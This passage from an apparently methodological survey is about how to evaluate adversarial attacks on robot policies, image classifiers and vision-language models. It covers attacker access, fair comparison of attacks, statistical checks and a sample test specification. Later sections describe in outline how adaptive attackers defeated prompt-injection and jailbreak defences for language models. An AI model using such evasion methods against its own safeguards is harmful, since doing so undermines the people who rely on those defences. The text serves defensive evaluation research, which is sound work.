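| Whether the task succeeded | *SABER*, *AdvNav* | Anyone watching who knows the task |
| Number of steps | *SABER* | A watcher with a stopwatch, roughly |
| Collisions, forces and joint limits | *SABER* | Someone with the robot's sensor logs |
| A clean run from the same starting point | *SABER*, *AdvNav* | Someone who can reset the scene |
| Probability of each action | *AdvNav* | The operator, or a customer whose interface returns it |
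| Distance to the goal and the correct route | *AdvNav* | Someone with a map and the robot's orders |
| True reward at every step | *SEBA* | Whoever defined the reward |

A bystander could see a robot arm knock over a cup but couldn't count 600 violations in a run. Resetting the scene is even harder, because the boxes and workers in a warehouse won't all be in the same positions for a second attempt.

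Some researchers state openly what they assume about the attacker. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) specifies that the attacker can measure the state and knows the victim's reward. McMahan and colleagues require that the attacker can observe the victim's interaction with its environment.

An evaluator can reply that this access is legitimate, since the purpose is to find failures before anyone else does. Engineers have long tested safety-critical systems this way. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure, such as an aircraft collision, without knowledge of the system's internals. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the tester can reset the simulator to its initial state and advance it one step at a time. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially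 Observable Stochastic Systems* (2023) makes restarting an explicit action in the tester's decision process.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls the tested system a black box and the simulator a grey box, because the simulator reveals how probable each event was and how close the system came to failing. Threat models for robot attacks could likewise list access to the model separately from access to the world it acts in. *SABER* and *AdvNav* would then be black-box attacks with extensive simulator access.

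A success rate obtained with that access shows that harmful inputs exist and that a tester can find them, but not how often an outsider would succeed or after how many attempts. Less access can lower the rate. In an ablation in *AdvNav*, the attack caused failure on 47.9 per cent of a sample of instructions with all its feedback, but on only 30.9 per cent without the action probabilities. Random search reached 23.4 per cent. Even without those probabilities, the attacker has to know the robot's goal and replay the route.

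A low success rate wouldn't show that the robot is safe from outsiders either, because they may be able to do things the test excludes, such as moving objects or speaking to the robot.

Some outsiders don't need to observe the target, because they can prepare the attack on a copy. The generator in *SEBA* needs no feedback once trained. Han and colleagues printed their finished patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm, leaving the instruction and the model unchanged. But an attacker with a copy of an open model also has its gradients, so a black-box test understates what that attacker can do. Assuming a secret model and a freely resettable world best fits an attacker who queries a hosted model from their own simulator, as *AdvNav* does with GPT-4V. That attacker can realistically run hundreds of trials, but still has to show that the result carries over to a real building.

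## Comparing setups and judging a reported result

One attack may have a higher success rate than another because it is stronger or because the attacker had more resources. Suya and colleagues, who classify attackers' knowledge along four axes, found that a published ranking of two attacks reversed when both attackers had the same resources.

### A ranking that changed with the surrogates

The ranking comes from *Diversity can be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), which compared its own attack, ODS-RGF, with Square Attack. ODS-RGF estimates the victim's gradient from queries and uses four surrogates to choose the directions it tries, while Square Attack had no surrogates. The victim was ResNet-50, an image classifier that returned all its class scores. For each of 300 photographs, the attacker had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, with $\|\delta\|_\infty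 \le 0.05$ and at most 60,000 queries.

Suya and colleagues also added surrogates to Square Attack. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first uses the surrogates to build an altered image and sends it to the victim model. It runs the ordinary Square Attack only if that image fails.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
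| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did, because most images never reached the search stage. If each image that reached it took 2,317 queries, an average of 117 means that the attack succeeded on the first query for about 95 per cent of images. An attack that combined transfer and search in this way had appeared before ODS-RGF.

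Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Their appendix includes ResNet-50 in the list of surrogates for all their attacks. If Hybrid-Square used that list against ResNet-50, the attacker already had the victim model, and the figure of 117 queries is far too optimistic. The re-run also covers only one norm, under which Tashiro and colleagues had themselves called the two attacks comparable. ODS-RGF's clearest advantage was under a Euclidean limit, where it needed 1,285 queries for a targeted attack, compared with 11,647 for Square Attack.

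These victims are classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so the numbers don't carry over to VLMs, but the missing baseline can matter just as much there. P-BO started from the loss of a surrogate, MiniGPT-4, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation started without a surrogate. A fairer baseline would first send images built on MiniGPT-4 and then run ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the ones that failed. M-Attack-V2 fools several commercial models on more than half of its images without victim feedback on those images, so any query-based attack that has surrogates should have to beat this transfer-then-search baseline.

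### Seven checks, and how a failure shows

1. Did both attackers get the same feedback? The check fails if one method's loss contains probabilities and the other's contains only replies or labels. In the comparison by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack on classifiers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeeded almost always. An attack that loses such a comparison may still be the better choice for a service that returns only text.

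2. Are $\varepsilon$ and the norm equal? Warning signs are a missing norm and average distortions that differ between attacks, as in the headline comparison by Domico and colleagues. The norm alone can reverse a ranking. In the untargeted tests by Tashiro and colleagues, ODS-RGF needed 144 queries against Square Attack's 647 under a Euclidean limit, but 78 against 60 under an $L_\infty$ limit. A generous $\varepsilon$ can also hide differences, because every attack then succeeds nearly always.

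3. Does the count include every query? An average that is too low to contain the failures gives this away. ODS-RGF failed on 7 of 300 images. At the full limit of 60,000 queries each, those failures alone would add 1,400 to the average, which is more than the published 1,242. If they did run to the limit, the true average is about 2,610, and ODS-RGF loses to Square Attack even without the hybrid. Computing time can change a ranking as well. Suya and colleagues found that a label-only Bayesian attack beat RayS when they counted queries and lost when they measured running time.

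4. Are the surrogates independent of the victim? Warning signs are much higher success on victims that share an encoder or a developer with the surrogates, and surrogates that the researchers picked by their results on the victim under test. The list may even include the victim.

5. Did the researchers fix the success test beforehand? Thresholds or judges that change between tables suggest that they didn't. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that many judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. They also warn that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same cases as the judge. For untargeted goals, a test with random noise is essential. In one of Suya and colleagues' experiments, Square Attack's first query, which is only noise, already succeeded on about 35 per cent of images.

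6. Did they record the victim's version and the date? A bare product name is the obvious sign that they didn't. Another is a baseline figure copied from an older paper that attacked "the same" service, which the provider may have changed since.

7. Did the attacker know about the defence? A success rate near zero is suspicious if the attack is older than the defence and the researchers ran it unchanged. In that case they have measured how well the defence stops people who don't know it is there.

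### How certain a success rate is

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images. The images are a sample, and another 100 would give a somewhat different count. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. With observed rate $\hat p$, $n$ images and $z = 1.96$, one common version (Wilson's) is

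$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

For 60 successes in 100, this gives about 50 to 69 per cent, and for 600 in 1,000 it gives 57 to 63 per cent. Tests on 100 images are common, and Suya and colleagues used 100 for their own transfer experiments.

Comparing two attacks on the same images requires more than a confidence interval for each success rate. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 images and attack B on 50. Only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds help to tell which is better. If A alone succeeds on 15 and B alone on 5, equally good attacks would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 per cent of the time. If the counts are 30 and 20, that figure rises to about 20 per cent. The success rates are the same in both cases, so papers should report how often each attack succeeded alone.

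If the victim model nearly always answers the same way about a given image, collecting five replies for each of 100 images gives little more information than collecting one reply for each. The evaluator can avoid overstating the precision of the overall success rate by calculating a rate for each image and treating those 100 rates as the sample.

If an attack fails in all $n$ independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 3 per cent for $n = 100$. None of these calculations account for a biased judge, a victim model that changed during the test, or an unrepresentative choice of images.

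### A complete specification

A hypothetical hosted service accepts an image but no prompt and returns one English caption. An evaluator could specify the test as follows.

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Victim | Version 2.3 of the service, from 1 to 12 March 2027; 20 unaltered reference images sent every day |
| Goal | The caption reports a target object, drawn at random from a list of 50, and does not report the photograph's own main object |
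| Images | 300 photographs of 512 × 512 pixels, drawn at random from a named public set; five clean captions for each, none of which meets the goal |
| Success test | Five captions per final image, of which at least three must pass; two people who don't know which attack was used must agree on each pass; refusals count as failures |
| Permitted changes | $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$ on a 0-to-1 scale, in the uploaded file, saved with 8 bits per value |
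| Knowledge of the model | None of the encoder, projector, language model or training data |
| Other knowledge | The clean image and the goal; not the preprocessing or the operator's instructions |
| Surrogates | Four named public encoders, chosen in tests on an open VLM; whether the service uses one of them is unknown |
| Defences | The attacker knows that a content filter checks uploads, but not its rules, and knows of no other defence |
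| Feedback | The caption or a refusal, as text; no scores and no response times |
| Query budget | 1,000 per image and 300,000 in total, including queries to discover the preprocessing; none for tuning; scoring queries are extra |
| Local computing | 30 minutes per image on one graphics card |
| Form of the attack | A separate search for each image, with no trained policy and so no decision process |
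| Controls | Random noise of the same maximum size; the transfer image alone, sent without any search |
| Results to report | Success rate with a 95 per cent interval, success at every number of queries, average queries over all attempts, refusals |

With 300 images, a success rate of 60 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 54 to 65 per cent. The human raters score only the final images. During the search, the attacker uses an automatic score, such as the similarity between the model's caption and a target sentence.

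"Unknown" is an acceptable entry if it is true. No one outside the company can tell whether the service uses one of the four encoders, so the evaluator has no basis for calling the surrogates "independent".

### The same service with token scores

Now suppose one entry changes. With each caption, the service also returns the probability of every possible token at each position.

Under the text-only specification, the attacker can send a transfer image, search for changes that make the caption more similar to the target sentence, or start from a picture of the target object and gradually change it towards the original photograph. With the last method, the attacker may run out of queries before the image is within 8/255 of the original.

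If the model returns scores, the attacker can measure progress before the caption changes, and so can use gradient estimates from pairs of queries, Square Attack or Bayesian optimisation on token probabilities. The attacker still cannot compute the loss for a whole target sentence while the caption departs from it early.

Some conclusions still hold after the change. The transfer image sent without any search succeeds as often as before, apart from sampling variation, because nobody used feedback to build it. A high success rate with text alone also remains valid, but a low one does not, so the evaluator has to run the new methods before calling the service robust. Conversely, success with scores does not show that customers of a text-only service could do the same.

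The attacks also have to be ranked again. The difference between the best success rates under the two specifications then estimates how much the scores help attackers, which a provider would want to know before offering the scores. This works only because the two specifications are otherwise identical.

### Realistic attackers and worst cases

The hypothetical evaluator gave the attacker roughly the access of a paying customer. Researchers disagree about whether that is the right attacker to test against.

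In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that research on attacks should be more realistic. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined some 9,000 web pages from July 2022 about which a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike the training data, and a small sample of the others contained tricks that had been known for decades. They also looked at a contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so the query count left out much of the effort behind the attacks.

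They conclude that threat models should describe the whole system and the attacker's costs, including human effort. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that it is often unclear who would want to carry out the attacks that academics demonstrate on production systems. In network intrusion detection, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real attackers have no access to gradients, and the systems aren't built for outsiders to query.

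This is good evidence about phishing and spam around 2022, but weaker evidence about VLMs, because an altered image that works may go unnoticed and never appear in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Their argument also applies to most black-box research. Someone who guesses doesn't run Bayesian optimisation over 1,000 queries either, so a black-box test isn't realistic just because it avoids gradients. Attackers who guess and attackers who optimise are also less different than they seem. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the same objection by assuming an attacker who runs much the same search but picks candidates at random. Such an attacker needs more attempts but may find the same weaknesses.

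Some defences that looked strong in their original tests have failed against stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences for language models against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their method to get around it. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences mark or repeat trusted text to stop the model from following instructions hidden elsewhere. They allowed as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones.

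Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that adaptive attacks had earlier defeated more than 50 published defences. It predicts fewer such re-tests for language models because they require more resources, so a mistaken claim of robustness may now stand for longer.

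These experiments concern text, but the image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues support the same point. A transfer test from unrelated surrogates would have made the open VLMs they tested look safe, although anyone with the weights could jailbreak them.

White-box tests therefore give safer support for a claim that a model resists small pixel changes, because gradient methods are good at finding the most damaging ones. They are less reliable for text. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on text as still unreliable and generally recommend searching over wording directly, which needs no gradients. Participants in their online contest found 443 successful attacks on the two defences mentioned above. If an attacker controls both the image and the text given to a VLM, a thorough test would use gradients for the image, and both automated search and human attackers for the text.

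A white-box attack isn't necessarily a strong test, either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed attacks can invalidate any claim of robustness that rests on them. Comparing a white-box attack with a black-box attack under the same limits can reveal some of these flaws. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack was badly chosen or badly run.

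Testers can also adapt their attacks without access to the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model devised attacks over hundreds of rounds, learning from the defender's replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent random draws, the filter's true failure rate would be below about 0.02 per cent. But they all came from one attacker, so that limit might not hold against another attacker that tries different methods.

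Rando and colleagues propose settling part of the dispute by asking researchers to state whether they study attacks for real-world security or for scientific understanding. They accept both reasons, but the appropriate test and the claim it supports depend on which one applies.

| Test | What frequent success supports | What rare success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, no feedback | Outsiders with these surrogates can do this | These surrogates and methods don't work; others might |
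| Queries, defence unknown to the attacker | Customers can do this with the stated feedback and budget | Uninformed customers are unlikely to manage it with these methods |
| Queries, defence known, large budget | The defence fails against informed outsiders | The deployed system resists strong outsiders, as far as anyone has tried; nothing follows for leaked weights |
| White-box, adapted to the defence | Harmful inputs exist, though outsiders may not find them | The model is probably robust within the permitted changes, if the attacks were strong |

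An outside evaluator of a closed service can't run the white-box test, so the strongest negative result they can report is that informed attackers failed within a stated budget. The provider can run the test and could publish the result. Researchers who propose a new defence have less excuse for leaving it out, since they can apply the defence to an open VLM and attack the defended model with full access.
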